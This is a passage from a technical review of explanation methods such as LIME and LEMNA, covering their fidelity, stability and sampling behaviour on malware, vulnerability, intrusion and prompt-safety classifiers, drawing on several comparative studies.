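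The comparison also depends on how LEMNA turns six lines into one prediction. If it averages them using the shares πₖ, which do not change with the input, the result is another straight line, no more flexible than LIME's surrogate. In the "not good" example, averaging the two lines equally gives 0.4 + 0.1 · good, with the same misleading +0.1 that LIME found.

LEMNA could instead take its prediction from the best of the six lines. But if "best" means closest to the classifier's score, LEMNA gets six attempts to match the score it is tested against, compared with LIME's one. Guo and colleagues say only that the fitted mixture produces the prediction, which could describe either procedure.

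The mixture also has K × (2 + M) parameters by Guo and colleagues' count, which is 1,212 for sequences of 200 bytes and 822 for the PDF features. Both exceed the 500 samples. A model with this much freedom can fit its samples closely with the wrong coefficients. Fused lasso removes most of the freedom on binary code, but Guo and colleagues effectively switched it off for PDFs.

### Tests that change the selected features

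Three further tests are more informative because they query the classifier again. Each test builds a new input from the features that an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the classifier assigns it to the same class as the explained input. The last column gives the percentage of new inputs for which it did, using LEMNA's top 25 features on O0 code.

| Test | New input | Good explanations give | LEMNA |
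|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the explained input with the selected features nullified | a low percentage | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | a random input of the opposite class with the selected features' values copied into it | a high percentage | 93.9% |
| Synthetic | the selected features' values with random values for all other features | a high percentage | 98.0% |

Small sets of features were often enough. Nullifying LEMNA's top five bytes, out of 200, left at most 25% of the function-start inputs in their original class, and nullifying 35 left almost none. In the augmentation test on PDFs, copying five features changed the class of 75% of the files. With five features in the synthetic test, 85% to 90% of the inputs received the expected class. Guo and colleagues report that LEMNA beat both LIME and a random choice of features by a wide margin in all three tests. (The later comparison by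 Warnecke and colleagues, on other systems and with a test like deduction, favoured LIME.)

These tests measure what a set of features does together, whereas LIME ranks features by their separate average effects. If any one of four 90 bytes is enough for the network to recognise padding, LIME gives each one a small coefficient, as it does with the hot readings in the temperature series. A method that marks the whole block will do better in the deduction test. Fused lasso could plausibly help in this way, but the tests compare complete methods, so they can't confirm that it did.

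Guo and colleagues also compared LEMNA's explanations with expert knowledge. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, a standard opening that saves the previous function's place in memory. For one such function, LEMNA highlighted bytes that match this rule. In another case, the network missed a function start at the byte 31, and LEMNA attributed the error to the preceding bytes 50 fd, which belong to a jump instruction that almost always occurs in the middle of functions. Such explanations are useful if they are right, but agreement with expert knowledge is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity. Guo and colleagues also chose these cases as representative examples.

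Their last experiment uses LEMNA to repair the classifiers. For each misclassified input, they took the five features that LEMNA identified as responsible, replaced their values with random ones to create a few new training examples, and retrained the network. Errors on PDFs fell from 41 to 15, and errors on O3 code from 124 to 54.

The classifiers would probably have improved less if LEMNA had picked irrelevant features, but Guo and colleagues did not repeat the repair with LIME's features or with random ones. The new examples also came from the test data. *Explaining DL*, the code repository for LEMNA and a related method, describes this step as patching "the testing errors" of the network. The retrained classifiers had therefore seen variants of the inputs that Guo and colleagues used to count the remaining errors, so the improvement may not carry over to new files.

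### No experiment separates the two changes

LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture and adds fused lasso. Two easy ablations, each removing one of these changes, could have measured how much each contributes. Setting K to 1 would have removed the mixture, and setting S to 10,000 on binary code would have removed fused lasso. Neither experiment appears in the main results or the six appendices.

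The closest thing is a test of how sensitive LEMNA is to its settings, again on O0 code. The last three columns use the top 25 features.

| Samples (N) | Linear models (K) | Limit (S) | Error | Deduction | Augmentation | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.79% | 93.94% | 98.04% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.94% | 94.32% | 98.18% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.80% | 93.71% | 97.89% |
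| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.83% | 93.21% | 97.73% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that LEMNA isn't sensitive to these settings, but their tests don't show what would happen without the limit or without the mixture. Raising S from 0.0001 to 0.001 still leaves all of a line's coefficients nearly equal, and a model with four lines is still a mixture.

Fused lasso can't explain all of LEMNA's gain over LIME. It limits the coefficients, and a limit never helps a linear model fit its own samples, because the best coefficients without the limit fit at least as well. It can improve predictions for other inputs by keeping the model from fitting noise, a real concern with 200 coefficients and 500 samples. So even if an ablation had shown that fused lasso helps on binary code, it might have helped because LEMNA had fewer separate numbers to estimate, not because neighbouring bytes depend on one another.

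The survey *SoK* calls LEMNA "a non-linear variant of LIME" without mentioning feature dependence. This description is closer to what the experiments can support than Guo and colleagues' claim that LIME has poor fidelity because its linearity and independence assumptions are both violated.

### LIME's worst result came on the PDF files

PDF features such as the number of JavaScript markers have no natural order, unlike the bytes of a program. Guo and colleagues considered them "relatively independent" and raised S to 10,000. With 135 coefficients, that limit would matter only if the 134 differences between neighbouring coefficients averaged about 75. The differences in a sensible fit will be far smaller, because the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1 and each feature is 0 or 1. On PDFs, LEMNA is therefore effectively a mixture regression without fused lasso. Warnecke and colleagues also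 used 10,000 for the two systems in their comparison whose features are not sequential.

The features are not really independent, as the two JavaScript counts in Warnecke and colleagues' data showed, but a small S would not have solved this. Fused lasso connects features that are next to each other in the list, and the two JavaScript features in Guo and colleagues' example explanations are numbers 31 and 33. A small S would have tied both of them to feature 32, regardless of what that feature measures.

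On these files, LIME did no better than choosing features at random. Guo and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Most features of a PDF are 0, which they say makes the decision boundary less smooth and harder for a linear model to approximate. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the boundary rather than dependence between features. LIME therefore failed most completely in the study on features that they regarded as nearly independent, and the version of LEMNA that outperformed it there made no allowance for dependence.

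Sparsity causes another problem, unrelated to smoothness. Nullifying a feature sets it to 0, so a feature that is already 0 stays the same in every perturbed sample, and no regression can recover its importance from those samples. Yet LEMNA's explanation of one malicious PDF lists five features, three of which are 0. All three are signs of a benign file, so their absence is a sensible reason to suspect malware, but nullifying features could not have revealed it.

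The repository *Explaining DL* suggests how this might have happened. Its PDF example fits a mixture regression, without fused lasso, to a group of real files from the training or test data rather than to altered copies of one file. Features that are 0 in one real file are 1 in others, so the regression can estimate their effects. The classifier in the repository is 99.18% accurate and the one in the LEMNA paper is 98.64% accurate, so this code may not have produced the published results.

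If LEMNA's model was fitted to real files and LIME's to perturbed samples, LEMNA's advantage in the PDF comparison may come as much from the data as from the mixture model. The augmentation test would add to that advantage, because copying zeros into a benign file erases the signs that it is benign, and only a method that can select zero-valued features benefits from this in the test.

### LEMNA keeps LIME's perturbed samples

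Guo and colleagues criticise LIME's treatment of dependent features, but LEMNA creates its samples the same way, by nullifying features at random. It therefore breaks up groups of bytes that always occur together in real code. LEMNA also doesn't weight errors by distance, so samples with many nullified features influence its fit more than they influence LIME's.

Machine code is easy to damage in this way. The bytes 83 ec 4c form a single instruction that reserves memory for a function. If nullifying a byte means setting it to zero, removing the 83 leaves 00 ec 4c, which a processor would decode as two unrelated instructions. Zero is also a real byte value, so setting bytes to zero doesn't change the four zeros in the padding instruction 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00, which appears in several of Guo and colleagues' examples. The network's score for a copy altered this way is as hard to interpret as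 its score for a sentence with half the words missing, and fitting six lines to these scores instead of one doesn't make them more meaningful.

Warnecke and colleagues point out that a known attack on LIME would also work on LEMNA, because both methods depend on the classifier's outputs for perturbed samples. The attack relies on these samples being easy to tell apart from real data. The owner of a biased classifier can detect them and use a different, harmless model to classify them, so that the explanation hides the bias.

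## Independent tests of LIME on security classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested LIME against their own method, LEMNA. Warnecke and colleagues, who proposed neither method, compared both with four other explanation methods on four security systems. On every system, LIME was better than LEMNA at finding the features that mattered to the classifier.

### Four detectors and six explanation methods

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four detectors from papers published in 2017 and 2018.

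| System | Looks for | Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | thousands of features, such as requested permissions and suspicious function calls | feedforward | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | malicious PDF files | 135 features of the file's structure | feedforward | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | the app's whole sequence of instructions, up to about 520,000 | convolutional | 94.9% |
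| VulDeePecker | vulnerable source code | 50 tokens from a C or C++ program | recurrent | 90.8% |

If dependence between features were LIME's main weakness, LIME should do worst on DAMD and VulDeePecker, whose inputs are sequences. VulDeePecker is also a recurrent network, the type Guo and colleagues based their argument on. Its tokens depend heavily on one another because they follow programming-language syntax, where an opening bracket needs a closing one.

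LIME, LEMNA and SHAP need only the classifier's scores. The SHAP version in this comparison fits a weighted linear regression to perturbed samples, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The other three methods (Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP) need the network's parameters.

Gradients takes the rate at which the score changes with each feature at the input itself. This rate can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even if removing the feature would change the score a lot. Integrated gradients instead averages the rate along a straight path from a baseline x̃, such as a list of zeros, to the input x:

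rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

Suppose a classifier's score is x₁x₂, the baseline sets both features to 0 and the input sets both to 1. At a fraction α of the way from baseline to input, both features equal α, so the score's rate of change with respect to x₁ is also α. This rate averages 0.5 over the path. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, and the two add up to 1, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

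LRP starts from the network's output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, according to their contributions, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Neither integrated gradients nor LRP accounts for dependent features. In the example, integrated gradients returns the same two numbers as it would for a classifier that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and so does LIME if all copies have equal weight. The integrated gradients path also passes through off-distribution inputs, since no real file has half of a yes-or-no feature. So if these methods beat LIME, it is not because they handle dependence better.

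### Descriptive accuracy

Warnecke and colleagues call their main measure descriptive accuracy. They remove the k features an explanation ranks highest and record the classifier's new score for the class it originally predicted. They repeat this for larger k to get a curve, which they average over many inputs. If the top-ranked features are the ones the classifier relies on, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. If removing them leaves a score of 0.99 unchanged, the area stays close to 0.99.

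On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they removed features by setting them to zero. On DAMD, they replaced each removed instruction with one that does nothing, and on VulDeePecker, they replaced the numbers representing each removed token with zeros. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradients | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
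| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

On all four systems, LIME was the best of the three methods that use only the model's scores. On VulDeePecker it was the best of all six methods, though it led integrated gradients by only 0.003. Its lead over LEMNA was also largest there, at 0.193, even though VulDeePecker is the system where the dependence argument most clearly implies that LIME will fail.

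Warnecke and colleagues suggest that LIME did well on VulDeePecker because it removes whole tokens. The network represents each token as 200 numbers, and the methods with access to its parameters have to calculate a relevance for each number and add up the relevances. This can't be the whole explanation, because LEMNA and SHAP also remove whole tokens and still did worse than integrated gradients and LRP.

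The length of the input may matter more. LIME used 500 perturbed samples per explanation, which is ten for each of VulDeePecker's 50 tokens but only about one for every thousand instructions in DAMD's largest apps. LIME's area of 0.919 on DAMD means removing the instructions LIME ranked highest hardly affected the score.

Integrated gradients and LRP don't need samples, and on DAMD they were the only methods whose top-ranked instructions noticeably affected the classifier's predictions. For GoldDream, a family of Android malware, both marked the same sequence of instructions in every app. The sequence belongs to a routine that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves the information before the malware sends it to an external server.

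An example from VulDeePecker shows why Warnecke and colleagues measured accuracy instead of judging explanations by eye. In it, a program copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlighted the call to "memmove", which does the copying, and counted the earlier call to "wmemset" as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted "wmemset", which only fills the source buffer.

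A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, since the overflow happens in "memmove". But VulDeePecker had removed most of the code that creates the destination buffer and replaced the two sizes with the tokens "INT0" and "INT1". Warnecke and colleagues point out that the network's input doesn't show that these tokens stand for 50 and 100. The network can't have found the error the way a programmer would, so the explanation a programmer would prefer isn't necessarily more faithful to the network.

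### What could have biased the comparison

Warnecke and colleagues' own version of LEMNA used three linear models. Guo and colleagues had used six and found that four worked about as well, but they did not try three. Warnecke and colleagues' version of LIME also differed from the standard library, using a Lasso penalty and a tenth of the default number of samples. The developers of both methods might have objected to these settings.

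A falling score on this measure may partly reflect how unusual the input has become, because setting features to zero creates off-distribution inputs. LIME also chooses its features by setting random subsets to zero, so it selects for features that score well on this test. That could have helped it against LRP, but it can't explain LIME's lead over LEMNA or SHAP, which use the same kind of deletion. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros probably benefits in a similar way.

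The results are also old. All four detectors predate the spread of transformers, and two use lists of hand-designed features. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that dependent features make LIME worse than LEMNA on networks of that period, but new tests are needed to tell whether the same holds for current detectors.

### One-sided neighbourhoods

The same experiments exposed a failure of LIME that doesn't require dependent features. Suppose a detector gives an app a malware score of 0.99 if it requests permission to send text messages and 0.01 if it doesn't. If an app has this permission, LIME removes it from many of the copies it makes of the app. Those copies score 0.01, so the permission gets a coefficient of 0.98. If an app doesn't have the permission, every copy also lacks it and scores 0.01, so every coefficient is zero. The second app's neighbourhood is one-sided because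 it contains only inputs that the detector considers benign.

The zeros are correct only in the sense that no deletion changes the score. They don't show that the detector classified the app as benign because a feature is missing.

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. To test this, they perturbed each input and counted how many of the resulting samples the detector assigned to the opposite class. About half would be ideal, but they found that 5% was sometimes enough. The table gives the percentage of inputs that reached 5%. For two systems, their paper gives different figures in different places.

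| System | Benign inputs | Malicious or vulnerable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2 to 32.6 | 97.1 |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5 | 98.9 |
| DAMD | 2.8 to 5.9 | 94.8 |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5 | 99.8 |

In the main text, the figure for benign apps in Drebin+ is 31%, so more than two thirds fell short. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the features. Removing the few features that make an app malicious makes it look benign, but many features are typical of benign apps, and removing some of them usually changes nothing.

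The 5% threshold is only a rough guide to whether LIME will work, because LIME fits scores rather than classes. If a benign app's malware score varies between 0.02 and 0.40 across the copies, the regression has variation to fit even though every copy is classified as benign. Too little variation is most of a problem for detectors that are almost certain about every copy.

How one-sided the neighbourhood is also depends on how LIME draws its samples. Warnecke and colleagues only set features to zero, whereas the library's tabular version draws each value from the training data, so it can add a permission as well as remove one. If 5% of training apps request the permission, about 5% of the samples would have it, and LIME could detect its effect. But this version draws each feature separately, so it also produces combinations of features that no real app has.

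How much the problem matters depends on who reads the explanations. *SoK* distinguishes the users of a security classifier, such as malware analysts, from its designers. An analyst investigating alerts mostly needs explanations for files the detector has flagged, nearly all of which have a usable neighbourhood. A designer also wants to know why the detector missed a malicious file. Because the detector classified that file as benign, its neighbourhood may well be one-sided. Only 22.3% of the work that *SoK* reviewed supports designers, which may be one reason this failure gets little attention.

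Methods that calculate relevance from the network's parameters are complete by Warnecke and colleagues' definition, but their explanations of benign apps may not be useful. The relevance values from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the detector's score for the app and its score for a baseline. If the baseline is an empty list of features, and the detector is nearly certain that both it and the app are benign, that difference is close to zero. The method will still rank the features, but the ranking may reflect tiny effects or larger ones that cancel out.

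### Repeated runs, sparsity and speed

Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured the share of the top 10 features (top 50 on DAMD) that two runs had in common. Integrated gradients, LRP and Gradients are deterministic, so they score 1.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.391 | 0.431 | 0.310 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.454 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
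| DAMD | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.411 | 0.405 | 0.477 |

Two of LIME's top-10 lists typically shared about four features. On DAMD, two lists of 50 instructions shared less than one on average, about as many as two random selections of 50 from an app with 3,000 instructions. Because LIME used so few samples for so many instructions, the low overlap is only weak evidence about the effect of dependent features. LEMNA's mixture model and fused lasso hardly improved the overlap.

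On VulDeePecker, LIME had the best descriptive accuracy, but its lists of tokens changed from run to run. This could happen if the network can use several tokens interchangeably, because removing the tokens on different lists could then lower the score by similar amounts. In that case, an analyst who sees only one list would not know that removing other tokens would have lowered the score about as much.

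Analysts also need explanations that highlight only a few features. Warnecke and colleagues measured this sparsity by rescaling each explanation's relevance values to lie between −1 and 1 and calculating the share within a given distance of zero. Plotting that share as the distance grows from 0 to 1 gives another curve, and a larger area under it means that more features have values near zero. The area ranged from 0.745 to 0.833 for LIME, from 0.416 to 0.727 for LEMNA and from 0.839 to 0.999 for integrated gradients. Sparsity is only useful together with accuracy, because an explanation that highlights a few irrelevant features is also sparse.

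LIME was much faster than LEMNA. Fitting its surrogate took about 0.03 seconds per input on three systems and 0.74 seconds on DAMD. LEMNA took between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds on the same three systems and more than 11 minutes on DAMD, where the largest app took about an hour. These times exclude creating the perturbed samples and scoring them with the classifier.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for anyone with access to the network, and LIME otherwise. They warn that LIME can't explain some inputs well and may need to be run several times. For commercial products, they would rather have vendors supply explanations calculated from the network's parameters than have customers approximate them from outside.

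### A later test on malware and vulnerable code

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and LEMNA again on the detectors DAMD, VulDeePecker and DR-VGG. DAMD was trained on newer Android apps, from 2017 to 2019. DR-VGG detects Windows malware with a convolutional network that treats a program like an image, with up to 20,000 blocks of code as rows and 18 measurements of each block as columns.

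He and colleagues changed the test in ways that address some of the earlier weaknesses. For the two malware detectors, they used whole functions as features instead of single instructions, which keeps closely related instructions together and leaves far fewer coefficients to estimate. They replaced the top-ranked features with material from benign programs instead of zeros. They also explained only inputs that the detector had flagged, which avoided the one-sided neighbourhoods of benign files.

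The table shows how far the average risk score fell when the top 25 functions, or the top 10 tokens for VulDeePecker, were replaced. A larger drop is better. DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input.

| Method | DAMD | DR-VGG | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.345 |
| LEMNA | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.248 |
| Shapley values | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.486 |
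| Gradients | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.355 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.395 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.118 | 0.086 | 0.550 |

LIME came first on VulDeePecker in Warnecke and colleagues' test but fifth of six here, while Shapley values moved from last place to second. The two studies used the same network design and collection of code, so the ranking evidently depends heavily on details such as how tokens are removed and which software calculates the Shapley values. LIME's first place in 2020 is therefore not a good enough reason to choose it for recurrent networks.

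LIME's advantage over LEMNA held up better. LIME was ahead on DAMD and VulDeePecker and only slightly behind on DR-VGG. He and colleagues had expected LEMNA to do better than LIME on text-like inputs and recurrent networks, because LEMNA was designed for dependent features. VulDeePecker is the only one of the three detectors that fits this description, and LIME scored 39% higher than LEMNA on it.

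This comparison also comes closer than the earlier ones to isolating the effect of LEMNA's surrogate. He and colleagues implemented LEMNA by replacing the linear model in the LIME developers' code with a mixture regression and fused lasso. Both methods used 1,000 perturbed samples. However, as in the earlier comparison, LEMNA had three linear models instead of six, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

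None of the six methods performed well on the malware detectors. Replacing the 25 functions that LIME ranked highest lowered DAMD's average score by only 12 percentage points and DR-VGG's by 7. In a related test, He and colleagues found that DR-VGG's average malware score rose as they replaced more of the top-ranked functions. They conclude that most of DR-VGG's decisions depend on artefacts of the data rather than on malicious behaviour.

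He and colleagues then trained each classifier further on altered copies of its training files. LIME's scores rose by 9% on DAMD, 48% on DR-VGG and 4% on VulDeePecker, and the classifiers became slightly more accurate. As with text classifiers trained on masked words, part of LIME's weakness may therefore lie in how the classifier responds to altered inputs. But the extra training taught each classifier to call a malicious file harmless once the features that Gradients ranked most important were removed. The test measures nearly the same thing, so the scores were likely to improve anyway.

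### Intrusion detection

Network intrusion detectors add another difficulty, because they may judge a piece of traffic partly by what came before it. *xNIDS* (2023) argues that existing explanation methods cannot handle these earlier inputs or the complex dependencies between features of network data. Its method draws samples around the earlier inputs, tries to capture the dependencies and turns its explanations into defensive rules. On four intrusion detectors, it outperformed earlier methods in fidelity, sparsity, completeness and stability.

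As with LEMNA, this evidence comes from the method's developers and doesn't separate the effect of changing the sampling from the effect of changing how dependence is treated. The sampling change could easily matter more, since an explanation that ignores the earlier traffic leaves out part of the detector's input.

### Transformers that screen prompts

Prompt-safety classifiers check prompts to a large language model and block requests for harmful content. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested LIME on classifiers built from DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. Their own system, LEG, learns to classify a prompt and mark its unsafe words at the same time.

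For LIME, the researchers trained a separate DeBERTa classifier that only labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They created 1,500 copies of each prompt by deleting random words and fitted a surrogate to the 25 most informative words. They counted a word as unsafe if its coefficient exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data.

The table gives F1 scores on three collections of prompts, with the larger of two DeBERTa models. F1 combines the share of marked words that are unsafe, according to the reference labels, with the share of unsafe words that the method marks. A perfect score is 100. The word classifier is a DeBERTa model trained only to label words.

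| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word classifier | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

In these tests, the training and test prompts came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, LIME scored between 6.3 and 32.7 across both model sizes. ToxicChat0124 is hard for every method, probably because fewer than 7% of its prompts are unsafe, which leaves many safe prompts where a method can mark words by mistake.

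Islam and Surdeanu took their reference labels from GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it why each prompt was safe and then why the same prompt was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false premise, and kept only the words it named both times. As a check, a human expert labelled 50 prompts from each collection. Agreement between the expert and the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44 for the three collections. Most disagreements were about where a phrase begins and ends.

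These scores therefore measure plausibility, and they favour LEG and the word classifier, which were trained on labels of the same kind. In the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the reference labels mark "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data". Suppose a classifier classifies a prompt as unsafe if it contains "hack" or "steal". A perfectly faithful explanation would mark only those two words, which are half of the labelled ones, and would get an F1 score of 67.

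The single threshold is also a problem for LIME because a threshold that works for a prompt with one unsafe word can miss every unsafe word in a prompt with many. If any one of several words is enough to make the classifier label the prompt unsafe, LIME gives each a small coefficient, as it does with the hot readings in the temperature series.

The comparison with SHAP is fairer, because Islam and Surdeanu applied both methods to the same classifiers and chose a threshold for each. SHAP scored higher than LIME in 16 of 18 combinations of training data, test data and model size. The comparison still measures plausibility, but neither method learned anything from the reference labels except its threshold.

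Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG's fidelity by masking the words it rated most unsafe. On AEGIS2.0, masking one word lowered the larger model's F1 score for classifying prompts from 87.8 to 66.1, and masking three lowered it to 37.8. They report no such test for LIME. Its low scores therefore show that it rarely marks the words GPT-4o-mini would mark, but they don't show whether it finds the words the transformer uses.

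## Instability that feature dependence does not explain

LIME's lists of important features changed from run to run on all four security systems that Warnecke and colleagues tested. Statistical dependence between features can't be the direct cause. The text version of LIME doesn't use the training data, so for a given classifier and text, its explanations would vary just as much if the words in that data occurred independently of each other. The tabular version uses the training data one column at a time, which leaves out any relation between columns.

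Interactions between words in the classifier affect LIME's stability more than dependence between the words does. If a text classifier's score is just a sum of contributions from each word, the linear surrogate fits it exactly, so any large enough set of samples gives the same coefficients at any bandwidth. With other classifiers, the surrogate can't match every score, and the coefficients depend on which samples LIME draws and how it weights them.

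The table shows which errors remain under ideal conditions, ignoring LIME's small ridge penalty.

| Source of error | If all features are independent | If the classifier also has no interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, text | remains | disappears, unless LIME drops some words |
| Random sampling, tabular | remains | remains |
| Dropping words from the surrogate | remains | remains |
| Choice of bandwidth | remains | disappears, unless LIME drops some words |
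| Division into bins, tabular | remains | remains |

### Sampling noise

A rough formula for the noise in LIME's text explanations follows from the matrices that Mardaoui and Garreau derive. If the surrogate typically differs from the classifier's scores by s, and LIME draws n samples at the default bandwidth, a coefficient's standard error is about 2.9 · s/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. This assumes a long text and differences unrelated to which words each perturbed copy keeps. When s is 0.1, the standard error is 0.004 for the default 5,000 samples and 0.013 for 500.

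In an experiment with a small decision tree and a review of 29 distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 50 samples per run. The coefficients varied widely between runs, as expected when a regression estimates 30 unknowns from so few samples. With 8,000 samples per run, they stayed close to the predicted values.

Noise matters more with extra features because each feature's share of the score usually shrinks while the noise does not. If 30 words share a score of 0.9 equally, each contributes 0.03, more than seven times the noise at 5,000 samples. If 1,000 instructions share it equally, each contributes 0.0009, less than a quarter of the noise. Getting back to the 30-word ratio of contribution to noise would take about 1,100 times as many samples, or more than five million.

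In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) trained a gradient boosting model (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) on loan data with 100 variables. The model performed well, but with so many variables, LIME gave many of them low coefficients of almost the same size.

One explanation for the instability is the way LIME weights its samples by distance. In a table with many columns, all samples are about equally far from the original, so the weights no longer pick out nearby ones. With 100 features and LIME's default tabular settings, a typical sample falls in a different bin from the original on 75 features, and hardly any samples do so on fewer than 60. The surrogate is then close to a global model, even though the bandwidth is meant to keep it local.

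### Words that LIME drops

By default, LIME shows ten words and refits the surrogate using only those ten. This causes an error even for a classifier that simply adds up a score for each word, and more samples don't remove it. A perturbed copy of the text that keeps one word probably keeps many others, so the regression attributes part of the unselected words' effect to the ten selected words.

Suppose a review has 100 distinct words, of which ten add 0.05 each to the score and the other 90 add 0.005 each, or 0.45 in total. If LIME selects the ten and drops the 90, then at the default bandwidth it adds about 7% of that 0.45, or 0.03, to the weight of each selected word. It therefore reports about 0.08 for words that add 0.05. The tabular version of LIME avoids this for classifiers without interactions, because it changes each feature independently of the others.

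### Why the concentration bound is so large

Mardaoui and Garreau's concentration theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to bring the coefficients close to their limiting values. For a classifier whose scores lie between 0 and 1, a text of d distinct words and a bandwidth ν, the number is

n ≥ 2⁹ · 70⁴ · d⁹ · exp(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

With this many samples, the whole list of coefficients is within a distance ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − η. For 30 words, an error of 0.1, a probability of 95% and the default bandwidth of 0.25, the formula gives about 10⁹⁶ samples. Doubling the number of words multiplies the number of samples by more than 500. Even without the exponential factor, 30 words would require about 10²⁶ samples.

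The theorem states that this many samples suffice, but fewer may also be enough. Much of the excess comes from one step in the proof. A regression can separate the effects of words only if its samples vary enough, which depends partly on how much the share of deleted words varies across the neighbourhood. To prove that this variation is never too small, Mardaoui and Garreau replace every sample's weight with the lowest possible one, the empty text's 0.0003, although the average weight is about 0.5.

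Their guaranteed minimum for the quantity that measures this variation is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but its actual value for a text of 30 words is about 0.3. The required sample size grows with the inverse fourth power of this quantity, so using the minimum instead of the actual value alone inflates the bound by a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on d is also too pessimistic. They saw no visible loss of accuracy between a text of 29 distinct words and one of 52, although d⁹ grows nearly 200-fold. The rough formula for the standard error is consistent with their suspicion, since it includes the number of samples and the size of the misses but not the number of words.

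The sample requirement in Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem for tabular data is similarly conservative. For ten features and the same accuracy, the theorem requires about 10²⁰ samples, but their runs with 5,000 samples matched the predicted coefficients of a linear model. In practice, they advise taking as many samples as possible.

### Bandwidth

In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default bandwidth of 0.25 is near the point where the sign changes.

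The earlier "not good" classifier shows how this can happen without noise. It computes 0.5 + 0.4 · good − 0.2 · not − 0.6 · good · not. If only these two words affect the score of a long review, the formulas for LIME's limiting coefficients give the following values for "good".

| Bandwidth | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|
| very large (all samples count equally) | +0.10 |
| 0.25 (default) | +0.02 |
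| 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.05 | −0.13 |

Each value is a correct average over its own neighbourhood. A smaller bandwidth gives more weight to copies that still contain "not", so the coefficient moves towards −0.2, the effect of "good" in the submitted text.

Without the product term, "good" would have a coefficient of 0.4 at every bandwidth. The bandwidth also has no effect on LIME's coefficients in the default tabular version if the classifier only adds up its features. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign with the bandwidth on a wine dataset, but their classifier was a kernel regressor, which combines features non-additively.

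In their earlier paper, Garreau and von Luxburg found an exception in a simplified version of tabular LIME that weights samples by their actual values instead of by the number of changed bins. For the linear function 10x₁ − 10x₂, which uses both features equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a bandwidth of 1. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

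A smaller bandwidth leaves fewer samples with any influence, which increases the noise. If the weights become small enough, the ridge penalty is no longer negligible and shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths for tabular data for similar reasons, but a large bandwidth makes the explanation less local.

### Bins that cancel a feature

LIME's division of feature values into bins can hide an important feature even when the classifier is linear and its inputs are all independent. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10. LIME gave clear non-zero coefficients with the default four bins, but with five bins all ten coefficients were close to zero for the same classifier and input.

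LIME compares the average score in the input's bin with the average over the other bins. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 1 in the classifier and a value of 1 in the input. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin, so LIME reports 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input falls in the middle bin, so LIME reports 0 − 0 = 0, even with unlimited samples.

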